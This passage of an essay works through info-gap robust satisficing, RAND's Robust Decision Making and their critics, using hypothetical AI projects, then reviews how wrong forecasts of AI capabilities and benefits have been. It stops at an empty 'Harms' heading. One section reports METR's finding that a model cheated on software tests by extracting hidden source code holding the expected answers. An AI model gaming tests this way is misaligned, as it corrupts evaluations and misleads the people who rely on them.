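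Ben-Haim works through the case of an engineer drilling a hole in a metal plate that will carry a load. Stress builds up around the edge of the hole, and the stress concentration factor measures how much, so a lower figure is better. The engineer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. The unpolished hole should be a perfect circle, with a predicted factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave fine blemishes that concentrate the stress severely. Polishing removes them but makes the hole slightly off-round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9.

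To calculate robustness, he describes the edge of the hole as a sum of waves of different frequencies and unknown heights. His model of the unpolished hole allows 100 frequencies, while his model of the polished hole allows only 20 and has smaller error scales. The robustness curves cross at a factor of 3.3, so an engineer should polish the hole only if a higher factor is acceptable.

An unpolished hole counts as the innovation in this example, even though it isn't new, because it has the better predicted outcome and the larger possible errors. An AI project that uses familiar methods on a much larger scale could count as the innovation for the same reasons, if nobody knows how well past experience carries over. Novelty is a common reason for large errors, but the calculation uses only the estimates and the error scales.

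Ben-Haim still presents the dilemma in these terms. In a talk abstract, *Innovation Dilemmas* (2024), he applies it to new water-supply technologies that should cost less than standard ones. Lower costs could raise demand for water, and future policy could change demand unexpectedly. He calls the resolution "never unambiguous", and repeats the phrase about public policy in *Info-Gap Theory* (2025).

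The calculation shows which option is more robust for a given requirement, but the decision-maker still has to choose the requirement. Ben-Haim illustrates this with two extremes. Something has to change if the present situation is plainly intolerable, but nobody needs to risk an innovation when things are entirely satisfactory. Most decisions lie between these extremes, so rules such as "always try to improve" can't settle them.

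### Windfalls and opportuneness

Errors can also be favourable. A's benefit might exceed its estimate, and its harm might turn out to be nothing. Ben-Haim measures this possibility with a second function. The decision-maker names a windfall value Vw, well above anything she needs, and finds the smallest h at which it becomes possible:

opportuneness(A, Vw) = min { h : [ max over U(h) of (b − d) ] ≥ Vw }

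A small number is better here, because it means the windfall becomes possible even if the estimates are only slightly wrong. But the windfall is merely possible at that h, whereas robustness gives a guarantee up to a certain h.

For a windfall of 120, A's opportuneness is 0.5, because at h = 0.5 its benefit could be 120 and its harm zero. B's harm could reach zero at h = 1, when its benefit could be 60. Harm can't fall further, so each additional unit of h adds only 10 to B's best value, and B can't reach 120 until h = 7. If harm could go below zero, B would reach 120 at h = 4.

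A is more opportune than B for every windfall above 40, because A's best value starts higher and rises faster. So if the decision-maker needs 20, robustness favors B while opportuneness favors A, but if she needs 35, both favor A. Ben-Haim shows that robustness and opportuneness often conflict but don't have to.

Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness mainly to support a robustness analysis. It can break a tie, as it would between A and B at a critical value of 32.5. It can also show when giving up a little robustness would make a windfall much easier to reach. At a critical value of 30, A's robustness is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, and a funder might accept the lower figure in return for a much better chance of something like 120. ("Chance" is loose, because neither function involves probabilities.)

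He observes that analysts in some areas of finance focus on favourable opportunities, while those in health and technological safety focus on avoiding unacceptable outcomes. An AI project can involve both finance and safety. Investors would receive much of any windfall from A, while people with no stake in the project might suffer much of the harm. It is hard to see why those people should accept less robustness so that investors can hope for 120.

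### Waiting is all or nothing

If waiting is certain to be worth zero, it meets any critical value of zero or less at every h, so its robustness is unlimited. It never meets a critical value above zero, so its robustness is then zero. Waiting also can't produce a windfall at any h.

As Ben-Haim points out, the decision-maker knows whether an option with a certain value will succeed or fail. If it will succeed, no alternative can have a higher probability of success, and if it will fail, no alternative can have a lower one. She can reach both conclusions without knowing any probabilities for A or B, which makes part of the choice very easy.

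Robust satisficing recommends waiting to someone who needs only to avoid a net loss. It recommends B to someone who needs a gain of less than 32.5, however small, and A to someone who needs between 32.5 and 70. For someone who needs 70 or more, no option has any robustness.

Such an abrupt switch is suspicious, and it disappears once the value of waiting is uncertain. Suppose again that the value of waiting may differ from zero by up to 10 for each unit of h. At a critical value of zero, the robustness of waiting is now zero rather than unlimited, because its nominal value only just meets the requirement and any unfavourable error would make it fall short. B's robustness at that critical value is 2. Waiting becomes more robust than B only if the decision-maker can accept a net loss of more than 40.

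The rule tells someone to wait only if she will tolerate a large loss. This is because a lax requirement allows for large errors, and waiting loses value more slowly than B as the errors grow. When the errors are small, B's head start of 40 matters more.

### Testing options in many simulated futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed a different approach to robustness, Robust Decision Making (RDM). Part of its background is an argument at RAND about computer models of combat. In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody could trust.

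Robust Decision Making (RDM) is one way to satisfice for robustness. According to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the goal of RDM is better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts and the people affected first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The analysts then simulate each option hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and record where it meets the goals. They use statistical methods to identify what the failures have in common. The group can then compare options, revise them or invent new ones, and run the simulation again.

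In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used an early version of this method to compare four climate policies, which were a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Their model simulated how firms adopt new technology and had thirty uncertain inputs. Even after they constrained it with economic theory, published estimates and fifty years of data, it could produce a vast range of futures. They searched for the most varied ones and ended up with 1,611. They then calculated each policy's regret in every one of these futures and looked for a policy with low regret in most of them. The combination of tax and subsidy did well by that test and by minimax regret.

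In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap theory and RDM to paths for greenhouse-gas emissions, where the climate might change abruptly past an unknown threshold. They found many similarities between the two methods. Both represent uncertainty as a set of possible futures and favour options whose performance doesn't depend much on which future occurs.

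But the two methods usually measure robustness differently. Info-gap robustness is the distance from the estimates to the nearest failure. RDM analysts often count the share of futures in which an option performs acceptably, so a failure close to the estimates counts the same as one far away. They can also judge acceptable performance by regret, as in the climate study, or measure robustness another way.

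Counting the simulated futures in which a project succeeds can rank projects differently from info-gap robustness. Suppose the decision-maker needs a value of at least 34, and an analyst spreads simulated futures evenly over every combination of benefit and harm possible at h = 1. A reaches 34 in 71.6% of its futures and B in 75.5%, so B ranks higher by this count. But A has the higher info-gap robustness, at 0.36 against 0.30. The rankings differ because smaller errors in the estimates can push B below 34, even though B falls below 34 in a smaller share of its futures.

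If the analyst instead spreads the futures over what is possible at h = 0.4, A also leads on this count, succeeding in 99.5% of them to B's 96.9%. The share of successes therefore depends on which futures the analyst includes, even when nobody claims to know the true limits. The info-gap measure avoids that choice but measures from the estimates, whereas an RDM analyst needn't use any single future as a starting point.

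RDM can also help to improve the options. Suppose the requirement is 20 and the futures again cover everything possible at h = 1. A falls short in about 17% of them, always with harm above 40 and benefit below 110. A designer who saw this could try adding safeguards that keep the harm below 40, and A would then meet the requirement throughout the range. The designer could use the info-gap calculation to score the revised project, but comparing the robustness of A and B wouldn't have suggested the revision.

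RDM therefore deals with some of the structural uncertainty that a fixed list of options leaves out, but only as far as the simulation represents what matters. A model of how people would use or misuse an unfamiliar AI system would rest on far less data than a climate model, which can draw on decades of economic data.

### Setting the critical value

Both methods need somebody to say what counts as acceptable, and sometimes the law already has. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies info-gap theory to a chemical spill above an aquifer that supplies a town with water, based on a real site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The choice is how much of the contaminant to dig out. Digging is expensive and exposes workers to the contaminant, but nobody knows how quickly whatever is left will reach the water. The regulator's limit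 on contamination serves as the critical value, and a stricter health recommendation can serve as the windfall.

A funder choosing between AI projects has no such limit for net value, so she has to set one. Her choice between A and B depends on that limit because their robustness lines cross. Suppose a laboratory's investors won't accept a net value below 35, while a government would accept 20. Even if the two agree on every estimate and every error scale, the laboratory picks A and the government picks B.

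Competition can also set the requirement. Ben-Haim notes that a product often needs only to be better than its rivals, which is a satisficing goal. If a laboratory expects a rival to produce something worth 50 and has to match it, its critical value is 50. At that value, only A has any robustness, and its robustness is just 0.2. Competition therefore favours the more uncertain project and leaves the laboratory less room for error.

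Ben-Haim suggests that the decision-maker look at the robustness curve before settling on a critical value. A funder who starts at 35 might notice that accepting 30 would double B's robustness from 0.25 to 0.5, while A's would rise only from 0.35 to 0.4. She may well decide that the extra robustness is worth giving up 5 units. But someone who already wants A can use the same freedom to set the critical value just above 32.5, where A is still more robust than B. For a public decision, at least, whoever sets the critical value should have to justify it without referring to either project.

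A single robustness figure also doesn't measure how badly a project might fail. With a critical value of 35, outcomes of 34 and −500 both count as failures. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe could set the critical value at the worst outcome she could survive. If that is −50, robustness is 1.2 for A and 4.5 for B. Waiting has a robustness of 5 if the estimate of its value may be off by up to 10 for each unit of h. The rule then favours waiting, though only narrowly over B.

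Satisficing can also use two requirements, one for net value and one for harm. A project has to meet both, so its robustness is the smaller of its robustness figures for the two. Suppose the laboratory needs a net value of at least 35 and a regulator won't allow harm above 42. A is guaranteed to meet the value requirement up to h = 0.35 but the harm limit only up to 0.2. B is guaranteed to meet the value requirement up to 0.25 and the harm limit up to 3.2. Their robustness is therefore 0.2 and 0.25, so B becomes the more robust choice even though the laboratory hasn't lowered the net value it requires.

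## Does robustness around an unreliable estimate tell us anything?

A robust satisficer doesn't have to say how large the errors could be, but she does have to start from an estimate. If that estimate is little better than a guess, it isn't obvious why its distance from failure should matter. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, thinks it doesn't matter. He began a campaign against info-gap decision theory at the end of 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, first issued in 2008 and later extended, he calls the theory a "voodoo decision theory". He objects that info-gap robustness describes only what happens near an estimate that nobody has reason to trust, and that the method is a form of maximin, which Ben-Haim denies.

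### A safe distance from a guess

Mathematicians and engineers have used a measure called the stability radius since the 1960s. If a system works for some values of a parameter and fails for others, its stability radius is the size of the largest ball around a nominal working value in which the system never fails. Info-gap robustness fits this definition. The critical value separates success from failure, and the error scales determine the ball's shape, which is a box for A and B.

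Sniedovich accepts using the stability radius when people know the nominal value. A strawberry grower, for instance, knows what temperature her greenhouse needs, so she can sensibly ask how far the temperature can stray before a climate-control unit can no longer handle it. Another grower has to buy a unit before she knows what she will grow. She can pick a temperature and do the same calculation, but she can't learn from the result whether the unit will suit the crop she ends up growing.

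He thinks Ben-Haim moved from the first grower's problem to the second's without changing the method. Ben-Haim's 1996 book on mechanical reliability dealt with departures from known conditions, such as small flaws in the shape of a thin shell. His 2001 and 2006 books apply the same formula to severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be badly wrong. Bad input doesn't usually produce good results, so anyone who claims that it does here needs to explain why.

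Changing an estimate can reverse the choice between projects A and B. At a critical value of 35, A's robustness is 0.35 and B's is 0.25, so a robust satisficer picks A. Suppose a second analyst estimates A's harm at 60 instead of 30 and keeps everything else the same, including the error scales. A's nominal value drops to 40 and its robustness to (40 − 35)/100 = 0.05, so a robust satisficer picks B.

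The choice switches once the estimate of A's harm passes 40, an increase of 10. That increase is only a sixth of the error scale the first analyst gave the estimate, and A's robustness is more than twice that fraction. Even so, an error this small in one estimate is enough to change which project looks more robust.

Robustness also doesn't depend on anything beyond the nearest failure. A's robustness is 0.35 whether h could reach 0.4 or 400, which Sniedovich finds absurd. He compares the method to hunting for a treasure that could be anywhere in Australia by searching around Melbourne. Info-gap would rank an option that fails at only one point, near the estimate, below an option that fails almost everywhere starting slightly farther away.

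This matters less for A and B, because their net value falls steadily as harm rises or benefit shrinks, so a single boundary separates success from failure. A real AI project might not be so simple. For example, modest commercial success could attract misuse, while great commercial success could pay for better safeguards.

Sniedovich describes a case in which part of the answer doesn't depend on the estimate. If there is only one unknown, and only one value at which success turns to failure, that value is the same for any estimate on the successful side. With A's benefit held at 100, A delivers at least 35 as long as its harm is no more than 65, whether the estimate of harm is 30 or 60. The calculation can therefore identify the conditions under which a project succeeds even if the estimate is poor. But a poor estimate undermines any ranking of projects by how far they seem from failure.

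### Why start from the estimate at all?

Ben-Haim replies that an analyst can't survey the whole range of possibilities because the horizon of uncertainty is unknown. In a 2007 article, he and Jim Hall added that if analysts know anything, it is about central tendencies rather than bounds. This is a good reason to start from an estimate. A developer may have some evidence about how much harm a coding assistant will typically do but none about the most it could do.

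Sniedovich replies that in the published examples he has seen, sensible bounds were easy to find. In one, Ben-Haim schedules a project whose tasks should take between 1 and 6 units of time each, with a deadline of 30 at most. The model puts no upper limit on how long a task could take, even though any task longer than 30 would miss the deadline by itself. But this is a weak objection, because the schedule has already failed before the model reaches those longer durations, so including them does no harm.

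His own argument also claims too much. He says that under severe uncertainty the truth is highly unlikely to lie near the estimate, and he draws the safe region as a speck on an infinite line. But he also insists that under such uncertainty nobody has any idea which values are more likely than others, in which case nobody can say that the truth is unlikely to lie near the estimate. Any finite region is a speck on an infinite line, so his drawing would look the same for a project with a robustness of 1,000.

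A weaker version of the objection still holds. Robustness gives no grounds for believing that the truth is near the estimate, so those grounds must come from elsewhere. A robustness of 0.35 is some reason for confidence in A if its harm estimate of 30 comes from careful tests of similar systems, but no reason if the estimate is a rumour. Ben-Haim's formula gives the same robustness in both cases unless the analyst changes the error scales.

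### Maximin with a different payoff

The other objection is a piece of mathematics. Let u be a state, meaning a pair of true values for a project's benefit and harm. Let I(q, u) equal 1 if project q is worth at least Vc in that state and 0 if it isn't. Then

robustness(q, Vc) = max over h ≥ 0 of [ min over u in U(h) of h × I(q, u) ]

Sniedovich explains this as a game against Nature. The decision-maker names an h, and Nature picks the worst state within U(h). She receives h if the project still meets the requirement in that state, and nothing otherwise, so she wants to name the largest h for which the project still meets it.

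| h named | A's lowest value | Payoff from A | B's lowest value | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 0.20 | 36 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 0.25 | 35 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 35 | 0.35 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

With a critical value of 35, her best payoff is 0.35 from A and 0.25 from B, which are the projects' robustness figures. If she chooses both the project and h, the decision becomes a single maximin problem.

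Ben-Haim argued in 1999 that robustness is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis", because the sets U(h) grow without limit and so for any bad event there is a worse one at a larger h. He also said that a maximin analyst has to fix h beforehand, whereas a robust satisficer asks only for an adequate outcome and finds out how large h can be. Sniedovich answers that "worst" here refers to the requirement, which a project either meets or fails, and nothing is worse than failing. He adds that maximin allows the decision-maker to choose h along with the project.

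He is right about the mathematics. The proof refutes Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Even the robustness curves are familiar, because an analyst who solved the ordinary maximin problem at every possible bound would get the lines 70 − 100h and 40 − 20h, and could read each project's robustness from them.

But two rules can both be cases of maximin and still give different advice. Maximin applied to net value can pick B where a robust satisficer picks A. Even maximizing expected value is a case of maximin if the payoff from each option is defined as its expected value whatever Nature does.

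Ben-Haim's reply therefore holds for the version of maximin that people normally use, which needs a bound on h. His method doesn't need one, because the requirement stops h from growing once a project can fail. But his method is still pessimistic, since a single bad combination of benefit and harm at a given h ends the guarantee, however many good combinations surround it.

### Is the more robust project likelier to succeed?

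People who read that A is more robust than B will probably conclude that A is more likely to deliver what they need. Ben-Haim wrote in 2006 that info-gap models allow no judgements of likelihood. In a 2008 report on invasive species, he and his colleagues described info-gap theory as seeking the decisions "most likely" to achieve an acceptable outcome. Sniedovich says these claims can't both be true.

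They can be reconciled by adding a condition. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, claims that robust satisficing is a better bet than optimising "in a wide class of situations". A simple case shows how this could be so. Suppose there is a single error in a project's net value, and write

true value = nominal value + S × Z

where S is the error scale of the net value and Z is the error divided by that scale. S is 100 for A and 20 for B, the rates at which their lowest values fall as h grows. The project succeeds if its true value is at least Vc, which means that

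Z ≥ −(nominal value − Vc)/S

The fraction on the right is the project's robustness, so the probability of success is the probability that Z is no lower than minus the robustness. If Z has the same distribution for both projects, whatever that distribution is, the more robust project is at least as likely to succeed as the other.

Suppose Z follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both projects. At a critical value of 35, A has about a 76% chance of success and B about 69%. If the standard deviation is 5 instead, the chances are 52.8% and 52.0%. A is still more likely to succeed, but only by 0.8 percentage points, so choosing it hardly matters.

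This helps with a dispute over an assumption that Hall and Hamish Harvey made in 2009, that values become less likely the further they lie from the estimate. Sniedovich objects that a very wide normal distribution satisfies the assumption, yet the true value is still unlikely to be near the estimate. This is a good objection to trusting either project, but it doesn't affect the comparison between them as long as the distribution of Z is equally wide for both.

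The comparison can fail when the widths differ. If B's standard deviation stays at 0.5 and A's rises to 1, A's probability of success falls to about 64%, below B's 69%, although A is still more robust. The assumption that values become less likely further from each estimate still holds, so it isn't enough to guarantee that the more robust project is more likely to succeed. At this critical value, the ranking by probability reverses once A's standard deviation is more than 1.4 times B's, because A's robustness is 1.4 times B's.

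Optimism has the same effect. If the standard deviations are equal but A's developers tend to overestimate its net value by more than 10, B becomes more likely to succeed.

A new kind of AI system seems unlikely to meet the condition. The analyst could estimate B's error scale from experience with similar systems, but would largely have to guess A's. For Z to have the same distribution, the analyst would have to judge the size of A's errors as accurately as B's, and no more optimistically, and also get the shape of the distribution right. A new system might usually perform close to its estimate but occasionally do far more harm, while a familiar one has small errors in both directions.

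Exact agreement is even harder to get when benefit and harm have separate errors. Harm accounts for 60% of A's error scale and 50% of B's, so the errors in their net values would be distributed differently even if each error had the same distribution relative to its scale. The difference is slight if the errors are independent and symmetric, but it could be large if harm is the estimate with the long tail.

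In his notes, Ben-Haim also considers what we might learn from animals. An animal can stay where it is feeding or use energy to move to a richer patch. Suppose that staying should yield 100 units of energy, that moving should yield 150 but use 30, and that both yields could err by the same unknown fraction. (These numbers are also invented.) Moving has the better estimate. But if the animal needs only 40 units to survive, staying is more robust, because it can withstand a 60% shortfall in yield while moving can withstand only 53%. If the animal needs 80 units, moving is more robust.

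Natural selection could favour an animal that chose by robustness if robust choices tended to help it survive. The animal's ancestors faced similar choices over many generations, and those that badly misjudged the scale of their errors would have been less likely to survive. A laboratory building its first system of a new kind has no history of similar choices to correct its misjudgements.

### Hidden probabilities

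In *Tough enough?*, the Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a related worry about robust satisficing. They examine the version used with RAND's RDM, not the info-gap version. They begin by explaining that robustness is attractive because an option that is best on someone's best-guess probabilities could be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Rules based only on the most pessimistic case, or only on the most pessimistic and most optimistic cases, don't solve the problem. Two policies might do equally well at the extremes while one does much better under moderate conditions, and such rules would rank them equally.

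RDM takes the middle into account by favouring the option that performs acceptably across more of the possibilities. But comparing options this way requires measuring how much of the range each group of possibilities takes up, and that measure looks a lot like a probability. The shares of successful futures given earlier, 71.6% for A and 75.5% for B, are the probabilities of success for someone who thinks every combination of benefit and harm in the range is equally likely.

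An early measure of robustness supports the suspicion. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta measured the robustness of an initial decision by the share of acceptable plans it left open. They pointed out that this amounted to treating all the plans as equally likely and counting each only as acceptable or not.

An analyst who says she can't give a single probability might instead consider every probability the evidence allows and count how many of them favour an option. Leonard Savage showed why this may not help. If she thinks the chance of horrific harm from AI is either 10% or 60%, and gives each figure equal weight, she is committed to a single probability of 35%.

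Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence. A measure is a probability only if exactly one of the things it ranges over is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the correct opinion is vague too, so no single probability in the set is the right one. On this view, measuring the set doesn't assign probabilities to anything. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this is. RDM researchers often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a right one to find. The defence also doesn't apply when analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen.

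This particular objection doesn't apply to info-gap analysis, because the method doesn't count futures. Its result depends only on the failure nearest to the estimate, so it also lacks RDM's main attraction. A moderate state affects the result only if it is that failure.

But the error scales involve a similar judgement. Preferring A because its robustness is 0.35 and B's is 0.25 assumes that a unit of h means the same thing for both projects. If the scales reflect how plausible different errors are, the method relies on information about likelihood more than Ben-Haim says. If they don't, there is no reason to prefer the larger number. Robustness can support a guarantee about one project, but comparing two requires some judgement about which errors are more credible.

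### Why settle for enough?

Someone can care about robustness and still want the best outcome. Sniedovich points out that people routinely maximise performance subject to a robustness requirement. A funder might require a value of at least 20 for every h up to 0.4, then choose the project with the highest nominal value. A and B both qualify, with robustness of 0.5 and 1.0, so she picks A for its higher nominal value. A robust satisficer who needs 20 picks B because it is more robust, giving up 30 in nominal value for protection against larger errors than the funder chose to guard against.

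Ben-Haim's warning that the highest predicted outcome has no robustness applies only when the decision-maker demands all of that outcome. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides 10 units between two assets with estimated returns of 6 and 5 per unit. Putting everything into the first gives the highest estimated return, 60. If she needs only 30, that choice has a robustness of 3, while the most robust split has a robustness of about 3.6 and an estimated return of 56.

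Herbert Simon's original reason for satisficing doesn't help here either. He had in mind someone who examines options one at a time and stops at the first good one to save effort. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that a robust satisficer compares options already in front of her. They look for another justification in the theory of voting.

We can treat each probability distribution the evidence allows as a voter. Under plurality voting, each distribution votes only for the option that is best under it, so the option that is best under the most distributions wins. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which each distribution votes for every option that is good enough under it.

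Approval voting can avoid a well-known fault of plurality voting, in which an option loses because it has been split into similar versions. Suppose 40% of voters prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a tax combined with a subsidy. The combined policy wins. But if it is split into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version, although nobody has changed their mind about the tax. Under approval voting, supporters of the combined policy can avoid this by approving both versions. The problem is serious for policy choices because an analyst can split almost any option into as many versions as she likes. For example, a laboratory could list project A once or list ten variants of it.

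The defence works only if "good enough" means a fixed level. RDM analysts often define it by regret, so adding an option can change what counts as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold instead, especially for global catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that nothing could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, even though regret would be zero. Info-gap already uses a fixed threshold, the critical value. Adding the reckless project C changed the choice between A and B under minimax regret, but it does not change the robustness of either under info-gap.

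The funder's rule does too, because she scores each project separately, so adding C can't change her ranking of A and B. The voting argument therefore favours satisficing over one kind of optimising but gives no reason to prefer it to optimising with a robustness requirement. Mogensen and Thorstad see a wider problem with the argument, since approval voting may be better than plurality voting but still worse than some other method that uses no threshold.

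Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso defend robust satisficing more directly, as a standard of rationality. They argue that maximising utility without meaningful probabilities may be self-deceptive. This is a persuasive criticism of false precision, but it is less persuasive as a case for robust satisficing in particular, since minimax regret and the funder's rule also work without probabilities.

Their argument is strongest when the requirement marks a real difference, such as survival, solvency or a legal limit. Even then, a satisficer needs a second standard to break ties. An option certain to yield 0 and another certain to yield 10 are both infinitely robust to a requirement of 0, but a rule that ranked them equally would be perverse. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a rational choice, so that a satisficer can still reject dominated options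 afterwards.

Ben-Haim adds that people often behave like robust satisficers. In a version of Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people draw from the first urn when black wins $1,000, and also when white does. No single probability for the second urn makes both choices best. Ben-Haim explains both choices by giving the unknown urn a larger error scale, which makes the known urn more robust. The explanation is plausible, but he can choose whatever scale fits the behaviour, and the fact that most people choose this way doesn't show that the choice is rational.

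We can't yet tell from experience whether robust satisficers do better at long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the tools are recent and the outcomes are decades away.

### Starting from several estimates

The obvious remedy for a doubtful estimate is to repeat the analysis with other estimates. In the table, only the estimate of A's harm changes.

| Estimated harm of A | A's robustness at Vc = 35 | A's robustness at Vc = 20 |
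|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

B's robustness is 0.25 at a requirement of 35 and 1.0 at a requirement of 20. Someone who needs 20 can stop arguing about A's harm, because B is more robust on every estimate in the table and would be even if A's estimated harm were zero. She should still check B's estimates. If B's harm were 20 instead of 10, its robustness would fall to 0.5, the same as A's on the original figures. For someone who needs 35, the exercise narrows the disagreement to whether A's harm is above or below 40.

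It doesn't tell her what to do about that disagreement. Sniedovich imagines four estimates whose best decisions are to go north, south, east and west, and asks where the decision-maker should go. Suppose three experts put A's harm at 20, 30 and 60. A's robustness at 35 is then 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05. Two of the three estimates favour A, and so does the average robustness of about 0.28. But if she judges each project by its lowest robustness, she picks B. Taking the average gives each expert equal weight, much as assigning them equal probabilities would. Taking the lowest figure is maximin again, and adding one pessimistic expert can change the answer.

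He suggests skipping the rival estimates and testing each option at points spread over the whole range of possibilities. This would reveal failures that a search around one estimate might miss. But an analyst still has to decide where the range ends and how to weigh the points, and she would have less need for info-gap theory if she knew how to do either.

Reporting the conditions for success avoids some of these difficulties. A developer can say that A is worth at least 35 if its benefit exceeds its harm by at least that much, and then look for evidence about whether it does. This statement doesn't depend on a starting estimate or an error scale. But it doesn't rank A against B unless someone can judge which project is more likely to meet its condition.

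Collecting more estimates does not correct an error that they all share. Three experts who rely on the same tests may agree closely and all miss the same kind of misuse. Their agreement would make A's harm look well understood, and an analyst who based the error scale on the spread of their answers would make the scale too small.

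## How wrong have estimates of AI's benefits and risks been?

Past estimates are the obvious source of error scales, but "error" can mean several things. A forecast error is the gap between a prediction and what happened. A measurement error is the gap between a test result and the thing tested, which already exists. Disagreement between experts shows that some are wrong but not which ones. An omitted hazard is one that nobody estimated. Most of the evidence concerns what AI systems can do, and much less concerns the benefits and harms that a decision-maker needs to compare.

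### Capabilities

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the test. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The highest estimate is at least about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same model and the same answers.

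The figures are also statistically uncertain. METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the lowest figure and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. The test has too few long tasks to narrow these intervals. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded from the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

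Forecasts of AI capability have more often been too low than too high. Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It asked about the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

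The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the problems change over time. GPT-5.2 got its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and later sets could be harder. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the institute asked its question, the four best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts expected the best score to double, and it went up fivefold because GPT-5.2 solved four more problems. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The forecast of the score was plainly wrong, but the error is weaker evidence that the experts misjudged the underlying ability.

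A longer record comes from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Answers are now known for 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four outcomes aren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores, so they look more like one large surprise than four separate ones. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four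 at about 1 in 32,000.

Some forecasts have been roughly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. One likely reason for the Cybench error is that some respondents judged the benchmark to be hard and didn't extrapolate from existing scores. Extrapolation also did well in the tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. However, many of the tournament's questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured these algorithms.

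### Benefits

A system's capability is a poor guide to its benefit. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The increase in coding activity was real, but anyone who used it to measure the tools' benefit would have made a measurement error, overstating the gain in releases by a factor of up to six.

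The ratio depends on whether the analyst compares gains or levels. Activity rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the gain in activity was six times the gain in releases. But activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times theirs, and 2.8 is only about twice 1.3. The ratio of gains is the right one for a funder deciding whether to pay for the tools, because she is paying for the gain and would have had the old output anyway.

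Benefit estimates can also be much too low. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eighty times, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026). If these rates compound, the company had planned to grow about 1.8 times in the quarter but tripled, which left it about 1.7 times as large as planned. The gap would reach eightfold only if the same pace lasted all year. Revenue is a benefit to Anthropic, and the benefit to everyone else could be larger or smaller.

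The tournament's largest errors about benefit were in climate technology, not AI. Experts predicted that machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air would remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 60 and 32 times the actual amount. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology, so it is risky to correct every technology forecast in the same direction.

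Nobody can yet check the largest claims about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists possible gains from rapid progress that include ten more years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't currently eradicate. These forecasts have no more of a track record than forecasts of catastrophe.

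### Harms

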